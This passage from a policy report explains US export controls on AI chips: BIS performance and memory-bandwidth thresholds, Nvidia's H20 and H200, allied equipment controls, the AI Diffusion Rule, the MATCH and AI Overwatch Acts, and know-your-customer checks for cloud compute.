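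The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) later explained that it had learned of chips outside the 2022 limits that could train models nearly as well as the controlled ones. In October 2023 it dropped the link-speed test and extended the licence requirement from China to all the countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, which also cover national security and missile technology concerns. A data-centre chip now needed a licence if it met any of these conditions:

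- a TPP of at least 4,800, whatever its density
- a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6
- a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2

For chips with a TPP below 4,800 and a density below 5.92, the exporter could instead notify BIS and ship if BIS did not object.

BIS added performance density because, under a limit on TPP alone, a buyer could have combined many small, efficient chips, each just under 4,800, to match a smaller number of controlled ones. Under the density test, a small chip with high performance per square millimetre needs a licence at a much lower TPP. A designer can still sell chips that don't need a licence, but those chips have to use more silicon for the same performance, which makes a large cluster more expensive to build and power.

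Nvidia again designed chips to stay within the limits. The H20 was 32 points under the TPP limit of 2,400 and had a density below 3.2. Two smaller chips also fell just outside the conditions, the L20 because of its density (about 3.1) and the L2 because of its TPP (about 1,540). Chips that are not designed or marketed for data centres need a licence only if their TPP is 4,800 or more. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card, scored about 5,300, so the company made a version for China that scored about 4,700.

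Designing a product to stay under a limit is legal, and any limit leaves some products below it. A limit's effect therefore depends on how much capability the buyer loses. An H800 buyer lost link speed, while an H20 buyer lost 85% of the H100's arithmetic performance. The 2023 limits, which the H20 was designed to meet, were thus much stricter for training than the earlier ones.

### Memory bandwidth

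The H20 gave up less performance in running a trained model than in training one. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory. The rate at which it can read them is its memory bandwidth, which TPP does not measure.

To generate each token for a single user, a chip running a model with 70 billion one-byte parameters must read 70 gigabytes from memory. The H100 can read 3,350 gigabytes per second, so it can produce at most about 48 tokens per second. The H20 can read 4,000, which allows about 57. The H20 is nearly a fifth faster for this user, despite having less than a sixth of the H100's arithmetic speed. Its arithmetic units could keep up with about 2,100 tokens per second, so they spend most of their time waiting for data.

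The H100 regains its advantage when a service has many users, because a chip can read the parameters once and apply them to many conversations. On the same figures, the H20 reaches the limit of its arithmetic at about 37 simultaneous conversations and the H100 at about 295. The H100 also has the advantage in reading long questions, which takes much more arithmetic than writing the answers. The H20 was therefore good for some kinds of work and poor for others, and it was hard to tell which from its TPP.

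US officials responded to the importance of memory in three steps. First, in December 2024, BIS added high-bandwidth memory to the control list as 3A090.c, as Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* describes. The control covered memory stacks with a bandwidth above two gigabytes per second per square millimetre, which included all high-bandwidth memory then in production. This made it harder for Chinese designers to build their own AI chips, but it did not stop sales of the H20, because the control did not cover memory already packaged with a processor.

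In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell China the H20 or any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its link speed or a combination of the two. Nvidia took a charge of about $4.5 billion for unsold stock and purchase commitments. By August the administration had agreed to license the H20 in return for 15% of the revenue, although Chinese authorities were by then discouraging companies from buying it. In January 2026 BIS included a limit on memory bandwidth in its conditions for licensing the H200, a much stronger chip.

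### The H200

The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 but more memory, and its memory bandwidth is 4,800 gigabytes per second. In December 2025, President Trump announced that he would allow its sale to approved customers in China, with 25% of the proceeds going to the United States. Until then, the best Nvidia chip that China could hope to buy legally was the H20, which has less than a sixth of the H200's TPP.

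BIS carried out the decision on 15 January 2026 by moving chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second to case-by-case review. AMD's MI325X, which BIS names alongside the H200, has a TPP of about 20,900 and only just qualifies. Nvidia's B200, from the newer Blackwell generation, exceeds both limits, with a TPP of about 36,000 and a bandwidth of about 8,000 gigabytes per second.

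The laboratory could test a sample of its own choosing instead of every chip. Besides the laboratory test and the cap on volume, the exporter had to certify that sales to China would not delay any American customer's order or take up factory capacity that American customers needed. It also had to list the chips' remote users who were in, or had a parent company in, any of eight places, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

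The more lenient review applied only to exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. To qualify, a chip made in Taiwan therefore had to pass through the United States on its way to Shanghai. A presumption of denial still applied to applications to sell the same chip to Russia, Iran or North Korea, or to a Chinese company's data centre in a third country.

BIS expected about 100 more licence applications a year, but Chinese companies bought few H200s. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a "paucity of orders" in November 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He attributed this to China's efforts to build its own chips, though he had little reason to blame the licence conditions, which his own administration wrote. Those conditions required an applicant's customer to accept American scrutiny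 of its security and its users, which may have deterred some buyers.

Nvidia said on its November earnings call that it had stopped selling licensed H200s, which are above the control limits. It still made $2.4 billion in China in the three months to October from less advanced chips that fall below the limits (Maggie Eastland, Bloomberg, December 2026).

### The AI Overwatch Act

BIS changed its policy on the H200 with a rule that took effect the day it was published. Members of Congress who opposed the sales have tried to put limits into law, where an administration could not remove them so easily. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI Overwatch Act by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026. According to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs*, a chip above the lower of the bill's two thresholds would need a licence, and nobody could export a chip above the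 higher one to a country of concern. Congress could also block an individual licence by passing a joint resolution. The president can veto a joint resolution, so blocking a licence he supported would usually take a two-thirds majority in both chambers.

Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, expected the upper tier to stop sales of Blackwell chips for at least two years. By December the period was at least 18 months, according to Eastland. The H200 would remain in the tier of chips that need a licence, which disappointed Meeks, who had proposed banning it as well. Among Republicans, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, objected that the bill would restrict the president's choices. Darrell Issa, who voted present, worried that congressional review at the end of the licensing process would delay production.

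On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include the bill in the annual defence authorisation act. He was the last lawmaker whose consent was needed. Congress still had to pass the act, as it has every year for more than half a century. The ban would make little immediate difference to sales, since BIS already refuses licences for Blackwell chips by default and Trump has repeatedly opposed selling them to China. It would mainly prevent him from changing his mind, as he did about the H200.

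### What foundries and packagers must check

Applying any of these limits requires knowing how powerful the chip is. This is easy to look up for an Nvidia product with a published specification, but harder for a foundry to determine when a customer sends in a new design and describes it as a chip for cars. The foundry's contract may forbid it to analyse the design, and a design file does not readily show how fast the finished chip will be. The customer may also send the silicon to another company for packaging, which can combine several pieces into one powerful chip.

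BIS first dealt with this in October 2023 by adding 13 Chinese developers of advanced chips to the Entity List, which meant foundries needed a licence to supply them (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*). It also told foundries to be suspicious of any product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. But a designer could set up a new company that was not on the list, and BIS found that a chip with fewer than 50 billion transistors could still exceed the performance limits.

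In January 2025 it reversed the burden of proof. When a foundry or packager wants to export a logic chip from the 16-nanometre generation or later, BIS presumes that it is a controlled data-centre chip, even if the customer says it is for a phone. The company could originally overcome the presumption in three ways:

- The designer is approved, meaning that US officials have vetted it, or authorised, meaning that it has its headquarters in Taiwan or a partner country, has no parent in a D:5 country or Macau, and lets the foundry report on it to BIS.
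- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside the D:5 countries and Macau, and attests that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- A packager on a list of 24 approved companies gives the same attestation.

The first list of approved designers had 33 names, including Nvidia, Apple and Tesla. For chips without high-bandwidth memory, the transistor limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029.

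Transistor count is a cruder measure than TPP, but a foundry can estimate it without understanding the design. It multiplies the area of the silicon by the number of transistors its process can fit into a square millimetre. At 100 million per square millimetre, for example, a chip reaches 30 billion transistors at 300 square millimetres. The count covers all the silicon in the finished package, so a designer cannot get under the limit by splitting a large chip into smaller pieces that are then packaged together.

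Foundries also have to report every quarter on what they make for authorised designers, and complete a customer questionnaire for each one. The questions include whether a freight company is listed as the final destination and whether anyone seems to be paying too much. A foundry that answers "yes" to a question must investigate before it goes ahead. Authorised status was meant to be temporary. BIS had planned to restrict it from April 2026 to companies that had applied for approval, and then only for 180 days. *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the April date to 31 December 2026.

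A designer could evade the transistor limit by splitting a powerful system between several finished chips, each under the limit. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026) reports that BIS wanted to stop Chinese-funded shell companies in Southeast Asia from having such chips made in South Korea and Taiwan. Its November 2026 rule therefore withdrew both kinds of attestation for any designer that is located in, or has an ultimate parent in, Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand, Brazil or a country in groups D:1, D:4 or D:5 (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). A foundry making chips for such a designer can now overcome the presumption only through the designer's own status.

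This also hurts honest companies. A Singaporean designer of an ordinary phone chip can no longer rely on its foundry's statement that the chip is too small to be controlled. Holland & Knight notes that designers based outside Taiwan and the partner countries, notably in Israel, cannot become authorised. If they design chips above the performance limits, their foundries need a licence for every destination until US officials approve the designer.

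### Many weak chips in one cluster

A buyer could use chips that fall below every limit and compensate for their weakness by buying more of them. Matching the peak arithmetic of 20,000 H100s would take about 134,000 H20s. The H20s would contain 6.7 times as much silicon and draw about 53 megawatts, compared with 14 for the H100s. At $12,000 each, the lower end of the price range that Reuters reported in early 2024, they would cost about $1.6 billion. The density test makes such a cluster much more expensive but not impossible, as BIS intended. The H20 also kept the H100's full link speed, which BIS had stopped limiting in 2023, so it was better suited to such a cluster than its TPP alone would indicate.

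Huawei has taken the same approach with its own processors. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that a Huawei system linking 384 of them had about 1.7 times the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's 72-chip Blackwell system, but used nearly four times the power. A state with enough money and electricity can evidently accept the need for more chips and power.

To catch such a cluster, a rule has to count the whole installation. Since October 2022, a BIS rule has required a licence for chips going into a supercomputer in China or another D:5 country, even if each chip is under the limits. It defines a supercomputer as a system that can perform 200 × 10^15 operations per second on 32-bit numbers, or half that on 64-bit numbers, within 41,600 cubic feet, about half the volume of an Olympic swimming pool. Around 4,500 H20s would meet this definition. The government cited the risk of use in a supercomputer when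 it required a licence for the H20 in April 2025. But the rule depends on the seller knowing where the chips will end up, and a buyer can divide its order among several companies or spread its servers over a larger building.

BIS has also tried adding up TPP across chips. Under an exception in the AI Diffusion Rule, a buyer in most countries could have received up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. BIS removed the exception in November 2026 along with the rest of the rule. Its new limit on renting to companies from D:5 countries applies to the total computing power of linked data centres, but the licence requirement covers only chips that exceed one of the single-chip limits.

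Gaming cards are the hardest case. A thousand cards like the one Nvidia adapted for China would have a combined TPP of about 4.7 million, equal to that of nearly 300 H100s. They lack the fast links needed to train a large model together, but each could run its own copy of a small one. A group that bought them a few at a time from ordinary shops in Europe would not need a licence.

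## Which supplier countries must take part

The limits on AI chips described so far are American, but many of the companies that must obey them are in Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Japan. A government can control exports from foreign suppliers in three ways. It can persuade every country that makes the item to require export licenses, reach agreement with only the few countries whose products a buyer cannot replace, or apply its own law abroad and punish foreign companies that disobey. For AI chips, the United States has relied mainly on its own law, backed by narrower understandings with the Netherlands and Japan about chipmaking equipment.

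### How earlier groups of suppliers worked

From 1950 to 1994, the United States and its allies restricted exports to the Soviet bloc and China through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). Members agreed unanimously on lists of controlled goods. A member that wanted to sell a listed machine to the Soviet Union needed an exception, which any other member could block. No treaty backed the committee, so a government that ignored a refusal risked angering the United States but did not risk a lawsuit.

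Three existing groups have wider membership and weaker powers than CoCom had. The Nuclear Suppliers Group formed after India tested a nuclear device in 1974, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied. The Missile Technology Control Regime covers rockets and drones, and is strictest about those that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. The Wassenaar Arrangement replaced CoCom in 1996 and covers conventional weapons and dual-use goods, which are civilian goods with military uses. All three groups adopt their control lists by consensus, but no treaty makes the lists binding. Each member writes them into its own law and decides its own licence applications.

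| | Members | Russia | China | If one member refuses a sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoCom | 17 at the end | Target | Target | No other member should make it |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | 48 | In | In | Others should consult before approving the same sale |
| Missile Technology Control Regime | 35 | In | Out | Others should consult before approving the same sale |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | 42 | In | Out | Others may approve it, and report doing so if the goods are sensitive |

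It is hard to tell how much these groups achieved. Soviet computer makers copied IBM machines and stayed years behind, but central planning would have held them back anyway. Some companies in CoCom countries also broke its rules. Between 1982 and 1984, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway sold the Soviet Union milling equipment suited to making quieter submarine propellers.

Argentina gave up its Condor II missile in the early 1990s, after American pressure and the new missile controls had cut it off from European suppliers. The controls did not stop North Korea, which never joined them, from selling missiles or missile technology to Iran, Pakistan and Syria.

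Researchers disagree about how well nuclear export controls have worked. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), R. Scott Kemp concluded from the history of the gas centrifuge that small teams of engineers had often built centrifuges with little foreign help, so denying parts to a determined state could not stop it. Lisa Langdon Koch argued in *Frustration and Delay* (2019) that controls had still slowed weapons programmes by pushing states into costlier and less reliable ways of getting equipment. Kemp's objection has less force for AI chips, because early centrifuges were far simpler than the machines in a modern chip factory, and no small team has ever reproduced an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine.

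### Russia's vote in Wassenaar

Agreeing on AI chip controls through Wassenaar, which already has a dual-use list, would be hard because Russia can block any addition to that list, including one meant to restrict sales to Russia. Western officials have complained since the invasion of Ukraine in 2022 that it does so regularly. The meetings are confidential, so outsiders cannot count the proposals that failed.

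Other members have got round the veto by adopting the same controls separately. In September 2024 BIS began requiring licences to export quantum computers and some advanced chipmaking equipment, but waived the requirement for countries that had adopted matching rules. Britain, France, Spain, Canada and Japan were among the countries writing similar lists. A year later the European Commission added similar items to the EU's common list. Kevin Wolf, a former head of US export control policy, and Emily Weinstein had proposed going further in *COCOM's Daughter?* (2022), with a new group of like-minded suppliers that would exclude Russia.

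The Wassenaar Arrangement would be unsuitable for this regime even if it expelled Russia. Taiwan, which makes most of the chips, is not a member. Under its founding document, the arrangement is not directed against any state, so it suits controls on terrorists better than controls designed for China. Its limit for computers is based on their speed with 64-bit numbers, but AI work mostly uses 16 bits or fewer. Members revise the control list only once a year, whereas BIS, acting alone, could rewrite its chip limits whenever it learned of a new way around them.

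### American law in place of agreement

The foreign direct product rule lets the United States act without anyone's vote. Suppose a British company designs an AI chip, a Taiwanese foundry makes it, and the British company wants to sell it to an internet company in Shanghai. No American firm takes part, and the chip never enters the United States. To find out whether it needs an American licence, the seller works through four questions:

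1. Is the chip one that the rule names? It is, if it exceeds the performance limits.
2. Does its production depend on American technology? It does if the designer used certain American software, or if the foundry has a major machine that someone built with American technology. The machine itself can come from any country.
3. Does the rule cover the buyer or the destination? China is in Country Group D:5, so it does.
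4. Does the seller know these facts, or have reason to know them?

If the answer to all four questions is yes, the seller needs a licence from BIS. The answer to the second is nearly always yes, because almost every advanced foundry uses machines from American makers such as Applied Materials and Lam Research.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended this reasoning to chipmaking equipment in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). It had found that Chinese chipmakers were still buying machines built outside the United States. The new rule covered such a machine if it contained even one chip from a factory with an American tool, and BIS told sellers to presume that any chip came from such a factory. Almost any modern machine contains a chip, so the rule could in principle cover a Dutch or Japanese machine with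 no American parts.

BIS then exempted most of the companies that could have tested this claim. The rule did not generally apply to exports from a list of allied countries, which included the Netherlands and Japan but not South Korea or Taiwan. Part of the rule also exempted exporters in any country with equivalent controls. BIS reasoned that the listed governments belonged to the existing export control groups and had the legal power to control the important machines themselves. The exemption therefore let allies keep American law from applying to their companies in exchange for regulating those companies themselves.

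Enforcing the foreign direct product rule also depends on allies, and an exemption doesn't remove that dependence. American officials cannot search a factory in Veldhoven, where ASML has its headquarters, without Dutch consent. They can fine a foreign company, cut it off from American parts and software, or seize its assets in the United States. These penalties work well against a company that needs American suppliers or customers. When BIS applied the rule in May 2020 to chips made for Huawei, TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders, even though Huawei was its second-largest customer.

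A foreign government can, however, order its companies to ignore American law. In 1982 the Reagan administration ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline to Western Europe. European governments told the companies to resume, and Washington withdrew the order within months. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* cites this case but predicts less resistance this time, because the pipeline mattered to Europe's energy supply, whereas sales of chipmaking machines to China matter mainly to a few companies.

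### What the main suppliers control themselves

The Netherlands has never licensed ASML to ship an extreme ultraviolet machine to China. Since September 2023 it has also required an export licence for ASML's more advanced deep ultraviolet machines. These use older technology, but a chipmaker can still print fine circuits with them by exposing each wafer several times. Japan began requiring export licences for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment in July 2023. Neither government named China in its rules.

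The Netherlands and Japan imposed their controls months after the United States, and Chinese chipmakers used the time to buy equipment. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 29% in 2023, although some of that increase came from older orders that ASML had been slow to fill. Japanese officials hesitated partly because they feared retaliation. Bloomberg reported in September 2024 that China had threatened to restrict Japan's access to critical minerals if it tightened its controls further.

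The largest remaining gap is maintenance. According to ChinaTalk, American toolmakers are barred from servicing their machines in Chinese factories that make advanced chips, but ASML and Tokyo Electron can still do so, even for machines their governments would no longer let them sell there. Both companies keep staff at customers' factories to calibrate machines and replace worn parts. Servicing can bring in as much as a quarter of a toolmaker's income.

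Most governments do not recognise Taiwan as a state, so it belongs to none of the international export control groups, but it copies their control lists into its own law. In June 2025 it added Huawei and SMIC, China's largest foundry, to a list of buyers that Taiwanese companies need permission to supply. South Korea is a Wassenaar member and has restricted exports to Russia. It has been more cautious about restricting exports to China, where Samsung and SK Hynix have factories that make a large share of their memory chips. South Korea has mainly complained about uncertainty over those factories. BIS announced in August 2025 that it would withdraw their standing permission to import American equipment, and later replaced it with approvals that the companies must renew every year.

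These governments control chipmaking equipment much more fully than finished AI chips, which they have largely left to American law. If Washington loosened its chip limits, as it did for the H200, the allies would have few rules of their own to replace them.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in its last week, in January 2025, is the closest any rule has come to a worldwide licensing system. Until then, BIS had required licences for AI chip exports to about 40 countries, and Chinese companies had moved much of their work to countries where none was needed. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a podcast about the new rule, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis said Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of data centre capacity in a few years, as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. Much of it was for ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and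 other Chinese companies.

The AI diffusion rule divided countries into three groups for its worldwide licence requirement. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* puts the middle group at about 120 countries.

| Group | Who was in it | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Partners | 18, including Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the Netherlands | No licence needed for local companies that certified how they would use the chips |
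| Capped countries | Most others, including India, Poland, Israel and Switzerland | Licences likely up to a national cap, then refused |
| Embargoed countries | Country Group D:5 and Macau | Refusal by default |

Whether a licence was needed depended on the company's home country as well as the chips' destination. A large data centre in Germany could get chips without a licence if its owner was German, but not if its owner was Polish.

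The *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), cited here from AGORA's unofficial copy, allowed each capped country 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, equivalent to about 50,000 H100s. A government could double this by giving the United States assurances about how it would protect the chips. Small orders that needed no licence did not count towards the cap.

The cap restricted the size of a country's AI industry more than its ability to train a single model. A country that put its whole allowance into one cluster and ran it for a year at 40% utilisation would have done about 6 × 10^26 operations, slightly more than Grok 4's training took.

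Most large data centres would have fallen under a separate scheme for trusted companies. A cloud company from the United States or a partner country could win approval to build almost anywhere outside the embargoed countries, provided it kept at least 75% of its AI computing power in the United States or partner countries. It could put no more than 7% in any one capped country, and an American company also had to keep half of its total in the United States. An American company with a million H100s could therefore have placed up to 70,000 in India, more than India's national cap. Lennart Heim of RAND said on the ChinaTalk podcast that the scheme could reduce paperwork, because one approval would replace a separate licence for each shipment.

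Companies from capped countries could also apply, but only for one country at a time and only if their government had an arrangement with the United States. The companies' allowance would have risen from about 40,000 H100s per country in early 2025 to about 320,000 in 2027.

In return for these larger volumes, the rule set detailed conditions. A trusted company had to:

- meet the security standard that the US government applies to cloud services holding its most sensitive unclassified data, with an outside assessor confirming this every year
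- keep windows out of its main server areas, and either have guards patrol around the clock or install alarms with a 15-minute response time
- report twice a year how many controlled chips it had at each site
- prove that it did not depend on advanced chips from Chinese or other embargoed makers
- refuse to train the largest closed models for customers from outside the partner countries without permission

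A company from a capped country also had to give BIS its customer list and show that it could verify its chips had not moved, for example by timing signals to a nearby server. A global regime would need the same combination of licences, customer checks and location checks.

Nvidia called the rule "unprecedented and misguided", according to Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025), and argued that it would stifle competition without making the United States safer. Nvidia had an interest in selling to the capped countries. Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, replied that the rule would keep the best technology from adversaries while sharing its benefits with partners. The European Commission objected that only some EU countries had unrestricted access. The partner list included ten of the 27 members, although the single market lets a company build its data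 centre in any of them.

Companies were supposed to start complying with the AI Diffusion rule on 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it would repeal the rule and, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, told BIS officials not to enforce it. Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* reports that BIS called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised a simpler one. BIS also said the rule had damaged American diplomacy, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025).

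The rule nevertheless formally remained in place for another 18 months. Pillsbury notes that companies had to judge for themselves how much risk to take in ignoring it. In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, whether the announcement itself counted as a new rule.

BIS formally repealed the rule on 19 November 2026. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) describes the remaining system, in which exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to about 45 countries, five of them newly added. A separate worldwide requirement depends on whom a data centre serves. There are no national caps. Some governments have negotiated their own terms instead. BIS presumes approval for most shipments to the United Arab Emirates and requires no licence for certain approved companies there.

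BIS never enforced the Diffusion Rule, so there is no evidence of whether 120 countries would have accepted their caps or looked for another supplier. The rule did show that one government could write a worldwide system in a single document and that the next administration could cancel it with a press release.

### The Match Act

The Match Act, which two Republican and two Democratic senators introduced in April 2026, would set allies a deadline instead of bargaining with them. The bill covers chipmaking equipment, not finished chips, but it matters to a chip regime because China could eventually use imported machines to become a second large supplier of AI chips.

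The sponsors' complaint is that American toolmakers lose business to foreign rivals under looser rules. Senator Pete Ricketts, in a joint announcement published by Senate Democrats, also argued that China uses front companies to get round controls on individual buyers. The remedy in the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) works in stages:

1. Within 60 days, the Commerce and State Departments list the machines and Chinese factories that matter most. They must begin talks with allied suppliers at once.
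2. Within 150 days, the two departments certify for each ally either that it has adopted matching controls or that diplomacy has failed.
3. They can extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if the ally is taking concrete steps.
4. If diplomacy has failed, the Commerce Department must apply American controls to the ally's machines.
5. The department may lift them if the ally later adopts rules with the same practical effect, and must restore them if the ally weakens those rules.

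The bill lets the department claim authority over any foreign machine that contains American content or a chip presumably made with American technology. It exempts existing factories in China with non-Chinese owners, an important concession to South Korea and Taiwan.

The Dutch government told POLITICO that the reach of the US MATCH Act was unacceptable between partners, as Stanciuc reported in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (2026). The government wants to decide each licence on its merits and regards export policy as a national matter, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). Critics quoted in the same article ask why ASML should lose sales while Nvidia continues to sell some chips to China. In December, the Dutch parliament wrote to Congress that the bill could weaken the technological lead it was meant to protect (The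 Hague Insider, *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act*, 2026).

ASML made a third of its €32.7 billion revenue in China in 2025, and its finance chief expected a full ban on servicing to cut revenue by 14 to 15%, according to IO+. Chinese memory makers have stockpiled enough ASML machines for three years of expansion, so a ban on new sales would take a long time to hurt them. A ban on servicing would act faster. IO+ estimates that it would begin to harm factories after 12 to 18 months, and some of the experts ChinaTalk cites expect the machines to stop within a year.

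ChinaTalk itself is skeptical, because most of the engineers who service the machines in China are Chinese and could keep doing that work for a new employer. Spare parts are a bigger problem for China, but Chinese companies already make some of them, including light sources for lithography machines. Chinese etching and deposition tools are also close to what an advanced factory needs. China lacks a good substitute only in lithography.

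By early December the Match Act was due to go into the same defence bill as the AI Overwatch Act. Eastland reports that it keeps the negotiation period, but that ASML and others would need American permission to service restricted machines instead of facing an outright ban. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* reports that the White House had given technical comments without endorsing the bill. If President Trump signed it by the end of December and the April timetable survived, the talks could run until May 2027, or August with the extension.

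A deadline gives allies a reason to stop delaying, and the offer to lift American controls encourages them to adopt their own. But an ally that adopts controls under threat may enforce them half-heartedly, and American officials would still depend on Dutch customs officers to check what leaves the Netherlands.

Pax Silica, which the US State Department launched in December 2025, is a non-binding declaration about securing supplies of minerals, energy, chips and data centres. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, Israel and Australia signed at the launch. The Netherlands attended without signing, and India joined in February 2026. The declaration mentions protecting sensitive technology, but it has no common list of controlled goods and no procedure for refusing a sale. Signing also does not guarantee members easier treatment from BIS, which added Singapore and four other countries to its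 licence requirement eleven months after the launch.

### One capable supplier outside

A regime can survive without a particular country if that country cannot supply what the members withhold. An advanced chip needs lithography, fabrication and memory, and withholding any one of these is enough to stop production. If the Netherlands withholds extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, for example, Japan's agreement to do the same makes no difference, because Japan does not make them.

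Where several countries make the same thing, all of them have to take part. South Korea and the United States both produce high-bandwidth memory, so an American refusal to sell it would achieve little if Korean companies could fill the order. The same applies to etching machines, which American, Japanese and increasingly Chinese companies make. American law can bind the Korean and Japanese companies as long as they depend on American technology and their governments tolerate it. It has little power over a Chinese company that BIS has already cut off, because the United States has nothing more to withhold from it.

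A supplier of complete AI chips would do the most damage by staying outside the regime, because its customers would not need any other supplier. The effect would depend on how many chips it could spare and how many the buyer wanted. To use invented figures, if it made the equivalent of a million H100s a year, a sanctioned state that wanted a cluster of 20,000 would need only 2% of that output, while a large country that wanted a million would need all of it. One outside supplier could therefore defeat the regime's controls on small sanctioned states long before it could equip a major rival of the United States.

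The members could refuse to buy chips from the outsider and could require their own customers to do the same, as the Diffusion Rule did when it made trusted companies prove that they did not depend on Chinese chips. That would shrink the outsider's market but leave it with more chips to sell to everyone else. North Korea kept selling missiles under heavy sanctions because it had few other ways to earn foreign currency. A large chipmaking country with other goods to sell, and more to fear from a well-armed neighbour or a terrorist group, might have its own reasons to refuse such buyers without joining the regime.

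## Identity checks on cloud customers

Cloud customers can use controlled chips without taking delivery of them. Most proposals for identifying these customers copy the know-your-customer (KYC) checks that governments require banks to run.

### How the banks' method would work in the cloud

The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 required American banks to report cash transactions above $10,000. Egan and Heim (2023) recount in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* that regulators did not enforce this between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 led to a sharp rise in reports, but also to more evasion, as customers broke large sums into deposits just under the limit. Congress later made this practice, known as structuring, a crime.

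Modern know-your-customer (KYC) checks have six steps. A bank identifies a new business customer from its registration papers, looks for the beneficial owner (the person who ultimately owns or controls the business), and judges how risky the customer is. Once the account is open, the bank watches for activity that doesn't fit, keeps records, and reports anything suspicious to the government. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries founded in 1989, sets the international standards and publishes a list of countries with weak safeguards.

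Suppose Larch Analytics, a fictional company registered in Cyprus, wants to rent 4,000 H100s from an American cloud company for 90 days. At $2.50 per chip per hour, the rental would cost about $22 million. The steps below mostly follow Egan and Heim's suggestions.

1. **Identity.** Larch supplies proof of incorporation, its registered address, its tax number and the names of its directors. The cloud company checks these against the Cypriot company register.
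2. **Ownership.** The usual test covers anyone who owns at least 25% of the customer or has substantial control over it. A fund in Dubai owns half of Larch, and one man owns 60% of the fund, so he indirectly owns 30% of Larch and must identify himself. If he owned 40% of the fund, his share of Larch would be only 20%, and only the vaguer test of control could catch him.
3. **Risk.** The cloud company looks for these names on the Entity List and the Treasury's sanctions lists, and asks where the money comes from and what the chips are for. If Larch were three weeks old and had no visible income, the company might pay investigators for a report on it.
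4. **Monitoring.** Egan and Heim suggest warnings when a customer reaches 50% and 80% of a set number of operations. If the threshold were GPT-4's 2.1 × 10^25 operations and the chips ran at 40% utilisation, Larch would reach the first warning on day 77. If it extended the rental, it would reach the second on day 123 and the threshold itself on day 154.
5. **Records.** The cloud company keeps the documents and the usage figures in case investigators need them later.
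6. **Reporting.** If an owner turns out to have close ties to a sanctioned state, the cloud company tells the government, which may order it to cut Larch off.

Egan and Heim see the ability to cut a customer off as the main advantage of renting chips over selling them. A seller cannot recall a chip from a buyer who proves dangerous, but a cloud company can end access at any time.

### What the provider can see

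Cloud companies generally promise not to look at their customers' code or data. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) studied the privacy policies of large and small providers and interviewed six of them to find out what providers could learn about customers without breaking that promise.

| Information | Does the provider already collect it? | Can the customer falsify it? |
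|---|---|---|
| Name, address, payment card, internet address | Yes | Much of it |
| Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes, for billing | Hardly at all |
| Power use, traffic between machines | Yes, for maintenance | Partly, probably by making the work slower |
| How busy each chip and its memory are | Some providers do | Partly, probably by making the work slower |
| The customer's code and data | No | The provider does not see it |

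A provider therefore has good evidence of how much computing power a customer uses, but weaker evidence of who the customer is.

A cloud provider can also often infer what kind of work a customer is running. In a large training run, thousands of chips stay busy at a fairly constant rate for weeks, exchange data in regular patterns and have little contact with the internet. In one study that Heim and colleagues cite, software given only such technical data recognised AI work across ten model designs with 95% accuracy. But researchers in this field mostly ran the test jobs themselves, on a small range of hardware, and made no effort to disguise them.

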